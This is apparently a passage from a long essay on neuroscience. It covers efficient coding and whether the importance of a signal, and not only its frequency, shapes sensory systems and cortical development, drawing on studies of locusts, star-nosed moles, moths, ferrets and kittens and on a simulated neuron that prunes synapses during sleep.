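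Efficient coding might still help an animal discover causes. Atick describes Barlow's argument that, to learn that one event predicts another, an animal has to know how often the two would occur together by chance. If its neurons represent independent events, it can work this out by multiplying their probabilities. Two events that each occur in one glimpse out of ten should coincide in one out of a hundred. If they coincide in five out of a hundred, this is a suspicious coincidence, meaning that they occur together more often than independent events would, and they may have a common cause. However, Laughlin's neuron provides no evidence that such learning takes place.

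The results also concern tuning, so they do not show whether the neurons contribute distinctions to a cause-effect structure. They support the argument's premise about scarcity, because they show that limited responses and limited numbers of neurons are devoted mainly to common stimuli. They give less support to its conclusion about the causes that matter most, since a common contrast may not matter to a fly. *A dynamic scale-mixture model of motion in natural scenes* (2025) calls the success of efficient coding one of the great triumphs of theoretical neuroscience, but adds that the brain must also pick out the features that matter most for survival. Koren and Panzeri likewise write that an efficient code should favour stimuli that are frequent or highly relevant to behaviour. Frequency and relevance favour different codes when a relevant signal is rare.

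## Grasshopper hearing, mole touch and the coding of important signals

Imagine a cricket with ten hearing neurons. Each neuron responds either to the songs of other crickets or to the calls of hunting bats, and misses half the signals of its kind, independently of the others. Two neurons of the same kind therefore both miss a signal a quarter of the time, and three an eighth of the time. Songs are 64 times as common as bat calls. If $a$ neurons respond to songs and the rest to bats, the expected loss for every 64 songs and one bat call is

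$$L = \frac{64}{2^{a}} + \frac{C}{2^{10-a}}$$

where missing a song costs 1 and missing a bat call costs $C$. The table gives this loss for three ways of dividing the neurons.

| Neurons for songs / bats | C = 1 | C = 64 | C = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 / 2 | 0.50 | 16.25 | 256.25 |
| 5 / 5 | 2.03 | 4.00 | 34.00 |
| 3 / 7 | 8.01 | 8.50 | 16.00 |

If both mistakes are equally harmful, all that matters is how often each sound occurs, and eight neurons should respond to songs. If missing a bat is 64 times as harmful, an even split is best. If it is 1,024 times as harmful, seven neurons should respond to bats. Every fourfold increase in the harm moves one more neuron from songs to bats.

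The best division depends only on how often each signal occurs multiplied by the harm of missing it. An even split would also be best if songs and bat calls were equally common and equally harmful to miss, so a biologist can't work out a signal's importance from the neurons alone. Showing that importance has shaped a sensory system requires a signal that is more important than expected from how often it occurs, and a way to measure its importance and how often it occurs without relying on the neurons' responses.

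### The sounds a locust's ear encodes best

Laughlin began with natural scenes and predicted how a neuron should respond. In *Testing the Efficiency of Sensory Coding with Optimal Stimulus Ensembles* (2005), Machens, Gollisch and colleagues worked in the opposite direction. They recorded from single receptor neurons in the ears of migratory locusts, a kind of grasshopper, and searched for the sounds that each neuron's response carried the most information about. If efficient coding is right, these sounds should resemble those in the animal's surroundings.

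Their stimuli were 80-millisecond snippets of a tone whose loudness fluctuated at random. Two numbers described each snippet: its average loudness and the size of its fluctuations. A computer played each snippet in a set several times, estimated how much each one contributed to the information in the neuron's response, and chose new snippets similar to the most informative ones. In one typical run, the information stopped rising after about 20 rounds.

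When they counted only the number of spikes, the neuron carried about 48 bits per second, and the size of the fluctuations hardly mattered. When they also included the timing of the spikes, to within 2 milliseconds, it carried almost 420 bits per second. By this second measure, the best sounds had a moderate average loudness and strong fluctuations, with a standard deviation of about 10 decibels or more. Such sounds produced many different patterns of spikes, and a given sound produced nearly the same pattern each time.

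Machens and colleagues compared these sounds with recordings of environmental noise and of songs from four grasshopper species. Neither collection as a whole matched the sounds that the neurons encoded best when spike timing was taken into account. Some fragments did match, and almost all of them came from the songs, usually from the start or end of a "syllable", one of the short bursts of sound that make up a song. The researchers chose these fragments because they matched, so the neurons would be expected to encode them well, and the evidence comes instead from where the fragments occurred.

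Behavioural experiments had already shown that the starts and ends of syllables matter to grasshoppers. *Neural representation of calling songs and their behavioral relevance* describes the method, in which researchers play artificial songs, vary particular features and see which versions the animals accept. Grasshoppers recognise a song by how its loudness rises and falls. Machens and colleagues conclude that the receptors are suited to a few important moments rather than to the average sound. They suggest that sensory neurons match natural stimuli weighted by relevance to behaviour, much as $C$ gives extra weight to bat calls in the cricket example.

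However, this match doesn't show that the importance of the songs shaped the receptors. Machens and colleagues explicitly avoid that claim and think it far more likely that songs and ears evolved together. Simple model neurons, which have no evolutionary history, also encode strongly fluctuating signals best. The receptors were also from locusts, while the songs were from four species of another genus, *Chorthippus*.

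*Neurophysiology goes wild* describes a similar case further along the auditory pathway. In one of those *Chorthippus* species, a neuron called AN4 almost stops responding to a song if its syllables contain gaps of 2.5 to 4 milliseconds, and females reject songs with such gaps. Locusts have what is probably the same neuron, and it works in the same way, so AN4 may have had this property before the song evolved, rather than acquiring it as an adaptation for choosing mates. A signal from another animal that benefits from being heard can adapt to the neuron, and the two will then match even if the neuron has never changed.

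### The star-nosed mole's eleventh ray

Worms and insect larvae gain nothing from being easy for a predator to detect, so hunting provides a test without this complication. The star-nosed mole hunts small invertebrates in the muddy soil of wetlands. The 22 fleshy rays around its nostrils, 11 on each side, form a star that it uses for touch. Catania (2012) reports in *Evolution of brains and behavior for optimal foraging* that the star has about 25,000 tiny domed touch organs and more than 100,000 nerve fibres, five times as many touch fibres as a human hand has. The mole can touch 10 to 13 places a second with its star. When one of the outer rays touches something interesting, the mole jerks its nose so that the lowest pair of rays, ray 11 on each side, touches it too.

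If the 11 rays on one side shared everything equally, each would have about 9%. Ray 11 has much more than that in some respects but not in others.

| Quantity | Ray 11's share |
|---|---|
| Front surface of the star | 9% |
| Nerve fibres | about 10% |
| Map of the star in the brainstem | 14% |
| Map of the star in the cortex | 25% |
| Activation by touch while foraging | about 30% |

Sawyer and Catania (2016) measured the surface in *Somatosensory Organ Topography Across the Star of the Star-Nosed Mole (Condylura cristata)*, and Catania, Leitch and Gauthier (2011) measured the brainstem map in *A Star in the Brainstem Reveals the First Step of Cortical Magnification*. The other figures go back to work that Kenneth Catania and Jon Kaas published in 1997. The shares of fibres and activation are derived from estimates in *Expansion and contraction of resource allocation in sensory bottlenecks*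 (Edmondson, Jiménez Rodríguez and colleagues, 2022), which are based on that 1997 work.

The nerve supply doesn't explain why ray 11 has so much cortex. Sawyer and Catania found that touch organs are no denser on its front surface than on the other rays. Each organ on ray 11 has about seven nerve fibres, compared with four on the other rays, but ray 11 has few organs in total. This is partly because most rays have more organs around their tips, outside the area measured. Across all 11 rays, Catania and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between the number of fibres in a ray and the size of its brainstem map. For the cortical map the correlation was only 0.29, which is not evidence of a relation when there are so few rays. In mice, by contrast, the area of cortex for each whisker is proportional to the whisker's nerve supply.

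How often the mole uses each ray is a much better explanation. *Behavioral pieces of neuroethological puzzles* reports that the cortical area of each ray is closely proportional to how often it touches objects the mole is exploring. Edmondson and colleagues tested this with a version of efficient coding in which signals from many receptors have to pass through a smaller number of neurons. Their model explained 86% of the variation in cortical area when it included both the density of nerve fibres and the use of each ray. It did almost as well with use alone, and much worse with density alone. They didn't know how many neurons the signals pass through, so they chose the number that fitted best. That choice can't account for the result, because models with random densities and random use were fitted in the same way and explained none of the variation.

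The model includes no measure of importance, so a purely statistical account seems to be enough, but the statistics depend on what the mole does. Most of what the star touches in a tunnel is presumably soil, and ray 11 gets so many touches because the mole moves it onto anything that might be food. A brain that gave more cortex to the busiest inputs would then favour important stimuli, even without a separate record of their importance. This is one way importance could influence development and learning.

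The large cortical map may also develop before the mole has caught any prey. Catania and colleagues point out that ray 11 develops early, which could give its nerve fibres an advantage as the rays compete for space in the brain. Evolution would then have set much of the allocation in advance, and the map would match the adult's use of the ray without being caused by it.

Testing whether importance has an effect beyond frequency would require knowing how valuable each ray is to the mole. Catania offers a measure of the whole star's value that does not depend on neural responses. It is based on profitability, the energy a food item provides divided by the time needed to handle it. Star-nosed moles take an average of 0.227 seconds to handle a 10-joule piece of earthworm, which gives them about 44 joules per second. If they took half a second longer, they would get only 14. A short-tailed shrew,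 which competes with them for food, takes about 30 seconds to eat an 840-joule cricket and so gets about 28 joules per second.

These figures show why rapid touch is valuable where most prey is tiny, but not how much each ray contributes. Numbing one ray at a time and measuring how much less the mole caught would give a better estimate. If two rays touched objects equally often but numbing one reduced the catch more than numbing the other, a difference in their cortical areas could show an effect of importance.

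### Moths on islands without bats

A moth's ear is simpler than the mole's star or the locust's ear, and its main function is well known. *Adaptive auditory risk assessment in the dogbane tiger moth* explains that ears in the large group that includes noctuid and tiger moths evolved to detect bat sonar. A noctuid's ear has only two receptor cells for sound, one about 20 decibels less sensitive than the other. These moths take evasive action when they hear bat calls. *The anti-bat strategy of ultrasound absorption* reports that this gives them a 40–50% higher chance of survival than earless species in the same area.

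Most moths use their ears solely to detect bats, although wind and rustling leaves are presumably much more common in their lives than bat attacks. This suggests that frequency alone doesn't determine what an ear responds to. It is better evidence that importance matters than the mole's cortex provides, because the moth does nothing to make bat calls more frequent.

If moths' ears evolved to detect bats, they should deteriorate where there are no bats. Fullard, Ratcliffe and Soutar (2004), in *Extinction of the acoustic startle response in moths*, tested this on Tahiti and Moorea, Pacific islands where bats have never lived. They compared six noctuid species found only in the region with six that had arrived from elsewhere. Earlier research had shown that the local species still had ears like those of the newcomers, though somewhat less sensitive. But the local species had largely lost the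 normal startle response to bat calls. Someone who recorded only from their ears would wrongly conclude that they were well equipped to escape from bats.

A study of crickets helps to rule out a general decline in hearing. *Release from bats* (Fullard, ter Hofstede and colleagues, 2009) compared Pacific field crickets from Moorea, which has no bats, with those from Australia, where bats hunt them intensively. A neuron called AN2, whose main use is to make a flying cricket steer away from bats, was less sensitive in the Moorea crickets. Another auditory neuron, ON1, which also responds to the songs of other crickets, showed no such decline.

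Moths that fly only by day meet few bats, but their hearing does not always decline. Muma and Fullard, in *Persistence and regression of hearing in the exclusively diurnal moths*, found that one such species, *Trichodezia albovittata*, heard at least as well as a night-flying relative and still took evasive action when it heard ultrasound. They suggest that if it no longer meets bats at all, its ears no longer serve their original function. *Diurnal moths have larger hearing organs* adds that some day-flying moths are sensitive to lower-pitched sounds than bats make, so their ears may have acquired a new use. Comparisons between studies need care because Thevenon and Pfuhl (2018), in *Discrepancies in the spiking threshold and frequency sensitivity of nocturnal moths*, found several biases in the standard way of measuring moths' hearing.

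It is also unclear why hearing declines without bats. Selection may favour moths that save the energy their ears would use, which would fit the idea that scarce resources go to the causes that matter. But *The anti-bat strategy of ultrasound absorption* notes that no one has directly measured how much energy hearing uses. Random mutation could produce the same decline even if it saved no energy, as it did in Joshi and colleagues' animats once selection stopped.

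### Separating importance from frequency

Biologists have to estimate payoffs in nature, whereas the programmer of an evolutionary game sets them. Most of the biologists' methods are less independent of the nervous system than they seem. A female grasshopper can't reject a song for a short gap she can't hear, so her hearing partly determines which features matter in behavioural tests. The survival figures for moths come from comparing species that may differ in size and flight as well as in whether they have ears.

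Whether bats live on an island is a more independent measure, since a biologist can establish it without studying the moths. But an island without bats also has no bat calls, so an ear that adapted only to common sounds would lose its sensitivity there too. The decline on Tahiti and Moorea therefore can't show whether importance or frequency had maintained the moths' hearing. A better test would be a place where bats still call but have stopped eating moths. Moths there should keep their hearing if frequency maintains it, and gradually lose it if importance does.

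## How the visual cortex develops in natural and restricted surroundings

An animal's orientation tuning could match the edges in natural scenes because evolution fitted its genes to the scenes its ancestors saw. The developing brain could also produce this match through spontaneous activity, which occurs without a stimulus. Or the animal could acquire it by looking at the world. Only the last would fit the cortex to an individual's own surroundings. To separate these explanations, biologists record from animals that have not yet seen anything and control what young animals see.

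### Tuning before sight

Ferrets suit this research because they are born with an immature visual system and open their eyes about a month later. *Premature vision drives aberrant development of response properties in primary visual cortex* describes the usual account, in which development has two stages. Before the eyes open (or before birth, in primates), spontaneous activity in the retina and cortex shapes the brain's circuits. After that, activity evoked by what the animal sees refines them.

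Much of the early activity comes in retinal waves. A few of the retina's output cells fire a burst of spikes, and the activity spreads through their neighbours across part of the retina before it dies out. Nearby cells therefore fire at nearly the same time, while cells far apart or in different eyes usually do not. If a neuron further along the pathway strengthens inputs that arrive together, it will end up connected to one small region of the retina, and mostly to one eye. The waves resemble real scenes in that neighbouring points tend to be alike, though they carry no information about objects such as trees or prey.

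Some of the visual cortex's layout develops without neural activity, because chemical signals guide growing nerve fibres to roughly the right place. Orientation tuning does need activity, since it failed to develop normally when experimenters silenced the cortex of young ferrets with a drug. But it hardly seems to need vision, because ferrets reared in the dark still develop orientation maps.

Even a surplus of neurons for common orientations can appear without experience of natural scenes. Young ferrets have slightly more cortex devoted to near-horizontal edges than to others. This imbalance shrinks in the weeks after the eyes open, and ferrets reared in the dark develop a larger one. So a match between the orientations neurons prefer and those common in photographs, like the one Ganguli and Simoncelli found, is poor evidence that the animal learned anything from what it saw.

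Tuning to the direction of movement develops differently. *The development of direction selectivity in ferret visual cortex* (2006) found none when the eyes opened. The tuning appeared several days later and reached adult levels over the next two weeks, but it did not develop in ferrets reared in the dark. Letting those ferrets see after this period did not repair the damage. *Investigating the role of visual experience in the development of different functions* reports that a lack of visual experience seems to harm direction tuning much more in a motion area later in the visual pathway than in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes.

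Eye opening is also only a rough boundary between the two stages. Krug, Akerman and Thompson, in *Responses of neurons in neonatal cortex and thalamus to patterned visual stimulation*, showed patterns to ferrets through their closed eyelids as early as two weeks before their eyes opened. Many cortical neurons responded, and their responses depended on the pattern's orientation. A neuron that is already tuned when the eyes open may therefore have had some visual experience.

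### A code learned from photographs

Many neurons in the primary visual cortex, called simple cells, respond to edges at a particular position, angle and scale. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) asked whether a program could learn this tuning from photographs alone. The program searched for a sparse code, a form of efficient coding in which only a few units are active at a time.

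The program describes a small patch of a photograph, $I$, as a sum of filters $\phi_i$, each multiplied by a strength $a_i$. It tries to lower the cost

$$E = \sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y) - \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right)$$

The first part is the squared difference between the patch and its reconstruction, summed over all pixels. The second part penalises activity. $S$ is a function such as $|x|$ or $\log(1+x^2)$, $\sigma$ sets the scale, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of sparseness relative to accuracy.

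Suppose a patch contains a single slanted edge. One set of filters includes a filter for that edge and reproduces the patch perfectly using it alone, at a strength of 5. Another set lacks that filter but reproduces the patch equally well by combining two unrelated filters at strengths of 3 and 4. Both sets have a total squared activity of 25, but with $S(x)=|x|$ and the constants set to 1, the penalty is 5 for the first set and 7 for the second. Minimising the penalty therefore favours the first set.

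Learning alternates between two steps. The program first holds the filters fixed and finds the strengths that give each patch the lowest cost. It then changes each filter slightly:

$$\Delta\phi_i(x,y) = \eta\,\big\langle a_i\,[\,I(x,y)-\hat I(x,y)\,]\big\rangle$$

where $\hat I$ is the reconstruction, $\eta$ sets the speed of learning, and the angle brackets stand for an average over many patches. If a filter is active while the reconstruction lacks part of an edge, the filter gains some of the missing part.

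Olshausen and Field started with 192 random filters and trained them on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American Northwest. After about 400,000 presentations, most of the filters had turned into short edges or stripes, each confined to a small part of the patch. Together they covered the full range of positions, angles and scales. The filters were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, while the ratio for simple cells is about 2. An older method, principal component analysis, uses only how pairs of pixels vary together, and most of its filters resemble no known neurons in the cortex.

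Olshausen and Field also ran the program on artificial images they had made by adding together a few hidden components, such as sets of stripes. Starting from random filters, the program recovered the components. Each process that added a component was a causal feature, so here learning fitted the internal organisation to causes as well as to the frequencies of stimuli. This worked because the components were independent, mostly weak or absent, and simply added together. Objects in a real scene don't simply add together, because they hide one another.

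The experiment on photographs shows that an animal could learn edge-like tuning from natural scenes, but not that animals do. Natural selection could produce the same tuning over many generations by favouring genes for the right wiring. *Innate Visual Learning through Spontaneous Activity Patterns* (Albert, Schnabel and Field, 2008) suggests a third route, called innate learning, in which the brain applies the same learning strategy first to its own spontaneous activity and later to what the animal sees. Its simulations of spontaneous activity show how an animal might develop an efficient code before it has seen anything.

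In *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*, Berkes, White and Fiser measured the sparseness of cortical activity in 15 ferrets of different ages, from eye opening to adulthood, while the animals watched a film. All three measures fell with age, with rank correlations between −0.65 and −0.79, although one might expect the cortex to become sparser as it learns. *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* argues that this decline need not count against sparse coding, because activity can become less sparse in models that regulate each neuron's firing rate, even as they learn realistic filters. The decline therefore does not show how ferrets acquire their tuning.

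### Kittens among stripes

Changing what an animal sees tests this more directly. In 1970 Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper kept kittens in the dark except for about five hours a day, which each kitten spent in a tall cylinder with either vertical or horizontal stripes on its walls. A wide collar hid the kitten's own body from it. When Blakemore and Cooper later recorded from the visual cortex of two cats, they found no neurons in either that preferred orientations close to the one that cat had not seen.

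Michael Stryker and Helen Sherk repeated the cylinder experiment in 1975 and did not find the effect. They had sampled neurons more carefully. Neurons with similar preferences lie next to one another in the cortex, so a few neighbouring recordings can easily be unrepresentative. They did find a bias in kittens that had worn goggles with lines inside them. Goggles keep the lines at a constant angle to the head, whereas a kitten in a cylinder can tilt its head and see the stripes at another angle.

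Sengpiel, Stawinski and Bonhoeffer (1999), in *Influence of experience on orientation maps in cat visual cortex*, reduced the sampling problem by imaging a large area of cortex at once. Active cortex reflects slightly less light, so images taken while a cat views stripes at different angles show which areas respond most to each orientation. In kittens reared among stripes of a single orientation, up to twice as much cortex responded best to that orientation as to the one at right angles to it. But the cortex still responded to every orientation, and a large share of it responded best to orientations the kittens had never seen.

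Experience could have caused this bias by shifting some neurons' preference towards the stripes, or by preserving the neurons that already preferred the stripes while others stopped responding. For example, of 60 small patches in a kitten's cortex, 30 might be tuned to vertical and 30 to horizontal before the kitten sees only vertical stripes.

| | Vertical | Horizontal | Unresponsive |
|---|---|---|---|
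| When the eyes open | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| If experience preserves | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| If experience instructs | 40 | 20 | 0 |

Under both accounts, twice as many patches end up responding to vertical as to horizontal, so the ratio alone can't show which account is right. An investigator has to check whether more patches respond to vertical than before or whether other patches have stopped responding. Sengpiel and colleagues concluded that experience had shifted the preferences of some neurons towards the orientation the kittens saw.

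*Sensory experience modifies feature map relationships in visual cortex* provides further evidence that experience can rearrange a map. The experimenters reared cats with lenses that biased the two eyes towards orientations at right angles to each other. Normally, the points where areas for all orientations meet tend to lie near the middle of a strip of cortex that one eye dominates. In these cats the points were less concentrated there, as a computer model had predicted. Silencing neurons seems unlikely to move the points in this way.

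Experience seems to have less specific effects on direction tuning. Seeing moving stripes for a few hours can bring on this tuning in a young ferret, but many details of the tuning don't depend on which stripes the ferret saw. The circuit may already determine most of the tuning and need visual activity only to complete it.

The results from cats show that experience can do somewhat more than preserve responses that inheritance and spontaneous activity had already supplied. This supports the argument's claim that learning and development fit a system to its surroundings. But the kittens also kept a large amount of cortex for edges they had never seen, so development did not fit all the available neurons to the causes that were present. This may be useful, because a kitten that spends its first weeks in a dull corner of a barn will still need to see edges at every angle when it leaves.

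### Cortical activity in the dark

The rearing experiments measured tuning, which depends on everything between the eye and the neuron. Activity in the dark depends more on the connections within the brain. Recordings of this activity show whether it has anything in common with the cortex's responses to the outside world, though they can't identify distinctions in IIT's sense.

Pietro Berkes and colleagues made this comparison in *Spontaneous cortical activity reveals hallmarks of an optimal internal model* (2011). They assume that the cortex contains an internal model with expectations about what is likely to be out there. When a ferret sees an image, its cortical activity represents possible causes of that image, in proportion to how probable they are. In the dark there is no image to interpret, and activity represents the expectations alone. If the expectations are accurate,

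$$\sum_{y} P(x \mid y)\,P(y) = P(x)$$

where $P(x)$ is how probable the model makes a cause $x$ beforehand, $P(x \mid y)$ is its probability given an image $y$, and $P(y)$ is how often that image occurs in the environment. Suppose the model expects a vertical edge at a certain place 30% of the time. In a well-adapted ferret, the interpretations of all the scenes it meets should then include that edge 30% of the time on average. Patterns of activity should therefore be as common in the dark as they are, on average, during natural scenes.

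Berkes, David and colleagues (2010), in *Neural activity as samples*, describe the recordings. The team implanted 16 electrodes, 0.2 millimetres apart, in the primary visual cortex of awake ferrets aged between 29 days, when the eyes open, and 151 days, when the visual system is mature. The ferrets sat in the dark or watched a film, drifting stripes or flickering random blocks. For every 2 milliseconds, the researchers noted which electrodes had detected spikes, which allows $2^{16}$ or 65,536 patterns. They measured how far the frequencies of these patterns differed between two conditions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

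$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{x} P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

where $P(x)$ and $Q(x)$ are now the frequencies of pattern $x$ in the two conditions. The divergence is zero if every pattern is equally common in both.

In *Evidence of statistically optimal inference and learning in the visual cortex*, Berkes, Orban and colleagues compared visual cortex activity in the dark with activity during a film in 14 ferrets. The two were very different in the youngest ferrets, but the divergence between them fell with age. After visual development, it was less than 1.5% of the minimum number of bits needed to encode the activity.

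The team included the stripes and blocks because a mature cortex might simply produce similar patterns whatever the animal is looking at. Activity in the dark was significantly closer to the responses to the film than to the responses to either artificial stimulus, but only in the adult ferrets, the oldest group. Similarly, in the auditory cortex of adult ferrets, activity in silence differed about twice as much from responses to noise as from responses to speech. Human speech may have statistical regularities in common with the sounds ferrets need to hear, though it is not an obvious choice of natural sound for them.

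### The rival explanation from overall firing rate

In *Population Rate Dynamics and Multineuron Firing Patterns in Sensory Cortex* (2012), Michael Okun and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation. They recorded from anaesthetised rats and cats and found that how often each firing pattern occurred depended mainly on how active the whole population of neurons was from moment to moment. If the cortex alternates between bursts and silence in the same way in the dark and during a film, the patterns will look alike even if no particular neurons have learned to fire together. A simulated network with fixed, random connections showed similar changes when the researchers adjusted its overall activity.

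To test this explanation, they generated artificial data that kept each neuron's firing rate and the distribution of how many neurons fired at once, but were otherwise random. The dispute that followed was largely about which data to compare. Take four neurons, A to D. During a film none of them fires half the time, A and B fire together a quarter of the time, and C and D fire together for the remaining quarter. Suppose exactly the same happens in the dark. The artificial version of the dark data keeps the half with no firing but spreads the other half evenly over all six possible pairs, so each pair occurs a twelfth of the time. The divergences are then:

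- real film and real darkness: 0
- artificial film and artificial darkness: 0
- real film and artificial darkness: $2\times\frac{1}{4}\times\log_2 3 \approx 0.79$ bits

Okun and colleagues relied mainly on comparing one artificial data set with another. Fiser, Lengyel and colleagues (2013) objected in *How (not) to assess the importance of correlations* that the divergence between the artificial sets must be zero whenever the real data match exactly, so it can't show why they match. Only comparing real with artificial data can show which particular neurons fire together. In the ferret recordings, the divergence between real and artificial data did not fall significantly with age. In adults it was about 200 bits per second, compared with about 100 between the two sets of real data. Overall firing rate therefore can't fully explain the adult match, which depends partly on which neurons fire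 together.

Okun, Yger and Harris (2013), in a reply with the same main title, accepted this result but denied that it was evidence of learning. Their random network behaved the same way. Its activity with and without input diverged by 45 bits per second, or by 74 when they replaced one data set with its artificial version. Particular neurons fire together in both conditions because the same connections link them, even though those connections have not adapted to anything.

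This is a strong objection to treating the match as a sign of adaptation. Fiser and colleagues answer that a random network would also have to match natural films better than stripes or blocks, as the adult ferrets did, and that Okun and colleagues never tested whether their network does. The closer match to films is the best evidence in the ferret study. But films differ from stripes and blocks in many ways, including how evenly they drive the cortex, so it is still worth testing whether a random network would match them better too.

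Ferrets without normal vision provide more direct evidence about learning. Fiser and colleagues kept some ferrets' eyelids sewn shut until the experiment. Activity in the dark and during the film became more alike with age in these ferrets too, although some of the difference remained in adults. Okun and colleagues take this as proof that development without learning is a major factor. Fiser and colleagues stress that normal vision made the match significantly better in the oldest group. They add that the younger animals could still have learned from blurred light or from other senses. Learning from blurred light is plausible, because Krug and colleagues recorded responses through closed lids.

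The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Fiser and colleagues point out that the 2011 paper claimed that the visual cortex adapts to its environment, but left open whether visual experience or a developmental programme produces the adaptation. The results from animals whose eyelids were sewn shut suggest that both contribute, and that experience matters mainly late in development.

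### Different dimensions

Recordings from many more neurons have since cast doubt on how general the match is. In 2019 Carsen Stringer, Marius Pachitariu and colleagues published recordings of around ten thousand neurons at a time in the visual cortex of awake mice. Much of the spontaneous activity followed the mouse's movements, especially those of its face. The spontaneous activity shared only one dimension with the activity that pictures evoked.

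We can plot the activity of two neurons as a point on a graph, with one axis for each neuron. If a picture makes neuron A more active and neuron B less active by the same amount, while running makes both more active by the same amount, then the picture and the running move the point along lines at right angles to each other. A third neuron that received A's activity minus B's would respond to the picture but not to the running. With thousands of neurons there can be many such separate directions, so a cortex can carry activity related to both pictures and running with little interference.

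*Not so spontaneous* (2022) reviews similar findings in several species and concludes that spontaneous activity needs a new explanation. It reports that spontaneous and evoked activity become less alike as the circuit matures in developing animals. In *Spontaneous and evoked activity patterns diverge over development*, Avitan, Pujic, Mölter and their colleagues found such a trend in young zebrafish, the opposite of the trend in ferrets. But they recorded from the tectum, a visual area of the midbrain that may develop differently from the cortex.

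The mouse and ferret results may be compatible. In the ferrets, each of the 16 electrodes picked up several nearby neurons and the analysis covered 2 milliseconds at a time, whereas the mouse study followed single neurons over periods of about a second. Two sets of activity could share coarse, fast patterns but differ in how thousands of individual neurons vary together. Imaging of ferret cortex also partly supports the original trend. When the eyes first open, visual responses are unreliable and unlike spontaneous activity, but with experience the spontaneous activity changes to align with them.

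By 2026 neither view had displaced the other. Asabuki and Clopath (2025), in *Embedding stochastic dynamics of the environment in spontaneous activity by prediction-based plasticity*, still start from the idea that spontaneous activity reflects a learned model of the environment, and propose rules for changing synapses that would produce such activity. *Predictive learning rules generate a cortical-like replay of probabilistic sensory experiences* describes a simulated network that learns to replay its past inputs about as often as they occurred. Such networks show that learning could make spontaneous activity match the environment, much as Olshausen and Field showed that it could produce edge-like tuning, but they can't show how much of the match in a ferret comes from learning. Rearing ferrets among random blocks would be a better test, because if learning is responsible, their activity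 in the dark should come to resemble their responses to blocks more than their responses to films.

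## A model neuron that learns while awake and prunes during sleep

A brain that strengthens connections whenever it detects a suspicious coincidence will learn some coincidences that happened by chance, along with those that reflect real causes. *Sleep-Dependent Synaptic Down-Selection (II)* (Hashmi, Nere and Tononi, 2013) describes a test, using a simulated neuron, of a possible solution in which the brain strengthens connections while awake and selectively weakens them during sleep.

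The solution comes from the synaptic homeostasis hypothesis, which Giulio Tononi, the founder of IIT, and Chiara Cirelli proposed in 2003. According to the hypothesis, learning while awake increases the total strength of the brain's synapses (the junctions between neurons), and sleep reduces it. Without this reduction, synapses would use more and more energy and reach their maximum strength, leaving no room for further learning.

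### Six pairs of synapses

The simulated neuron either fires or stays silent. It has six pairs of synapses, labelled A to F. In each pair, one synapse carries feedforward signals, which start in the senses, and the other carries feedback from higher areas of the brain. Hashmi and colleagues assume that the two signals in a pair coincide, so there are only 64 ($2^6$) possible input patterns.

Each input is on 10% of the time, so if A and B were independent, they would be on together 1% of the time. In the simulated world they are on together 9% of the time, which is a suspicious coincidence. In the comparison condition, called Chance, each input is also on 10% of the time, but the inputs are independent. Any difference in how a neuron responds to the two conditions must therefore come from which inputs arrive together.

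Every synapse has a weight between 0 and 1. If $z$ is the total weight of the inputs that are on, the probability that the neuron fires is

$$p = 1 - e^{-z^4/4}$$

When every weight is 0.56, the neuron fires 2% of the time with one active input, 33% with two, and 86% with three. It therefore responds mainly to inputs that arrive together.

### Matching in a single neuron

Hashmi and colleagues define matching in general as the distance between two sets of cause-effect structures, those a system has in its world and those it has when exposed to noise. (Mayner and colleagues' later definition compares how much different structure the stimuli trigger.) For one neuron with two states, the 2013 version reduces to a difference between firing rates:

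$$M = P(\text{fires in the world}) - P(\text{fires under Chance})$$

A "uniform" neuron, with a weight of 0.56 on every input, fires 7.3% of the time in the world and 5.5% under Chance, so its matching is 0.018. A "specialised" neuron has the same total weight, but its weights are 1 on A and B and about 0.34 on each of the other four inputs. It is almost certain to fire when A and B are on together. It fires 10.0% of the time in the world and 7.7% under Chance, so its matching is 0.023.

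The improvement is small because the specialised neuron also fires more often under Chance. A or B alone makes it fire 22% of the time, and the weak synapses add further false alarms. If the four weak weights fell to zero, the neuron would fire 9.3% of the time in the world and 5.0% under Chance, and matching would rise to 0.043. The simulation's minimum total weight prevents this much pruning, but the calculation shows why some pruning helps.

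### A day of learning and a night of sleep

Each time the neuron fires while awake, it adds 0.01 to the weights of both synapses in every pair where both are active. Each time it fires during sleep, it subtracts 0.001 from the weight of the active synapse in every pair where only one is active, and it leaves the weights unchanged in pairs where both are active.

In the main experiment, a second regularity is added to the specialised neuron's environment, so that B and C often occur together, as A and B do. During the simulated day, the neuron is exposed only to this new pair, which occurs 9% of the time, and to an accidental pairing of B and D, which occurs 0.1% of the time.

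C's synapses become much stronger during the day, but synapses unrelated to either regularity also strengthen, though less. E is sometimes on when the neuron fires for another reason, and its synapses gain weight each time. At the start of the day, C's synapses gain weight only about four times as often as E's. By the end of the day, the neuron fires 13% of the time in the world and 11.1% under Chance, so matching has fallen even though the neuron has learned something true about its world.

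During the night, Hashmi and colleagues give the neuron patterns in which A and B coincide 4.5% of the time, as do B and C, while two accidental pairs coincide 0.1% of the time each. These patterns largely protect synapses A, B and C, while the others weaken more. The firing rates fall to 11.2% in the world and 8.1% under Chance, which raises matching well above its level before the day.

| Stage or alternative | Matching |
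|---|---|
| New world, before learning | 0.021 |
| After a day of learning | 0.019 |
| After learning, then selective weakening in sleep | 0.031 |
| After learning, then more learning instead of sleep | 0.016 |
| After strengthening and weakening in the same day | 0.0225 |

Extra learning makes matching worse because the synapses for B and C are already close to their maximum, while the unrelated ones can still grow. Weakening synapses during the day makes the neuron partly forget a regularity that still exists, because A and B do not coincide that day and A's synapses lose their protection. Hashmi and colleagues also tried strengthening synapses during sleep and then scaling all of them down equally. This gave lower matching than selective weakening, because it strengthened the accidental pairs too.

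### Old memories and new ones

When a regularity disappears from the world, the same cycle slowly removes it from the neuron. In another simulation, A and B stop coinciding, and B and C start. Matching drops from 0.023 to 0.0193 when the world changes, and to 0.0176 after a day of learning. One night of sleep raises it to 0.0195. Over many more days and nights, B and C regain during the day the weight they lose at night, while A only loses weight, and matching reaches 0.020.

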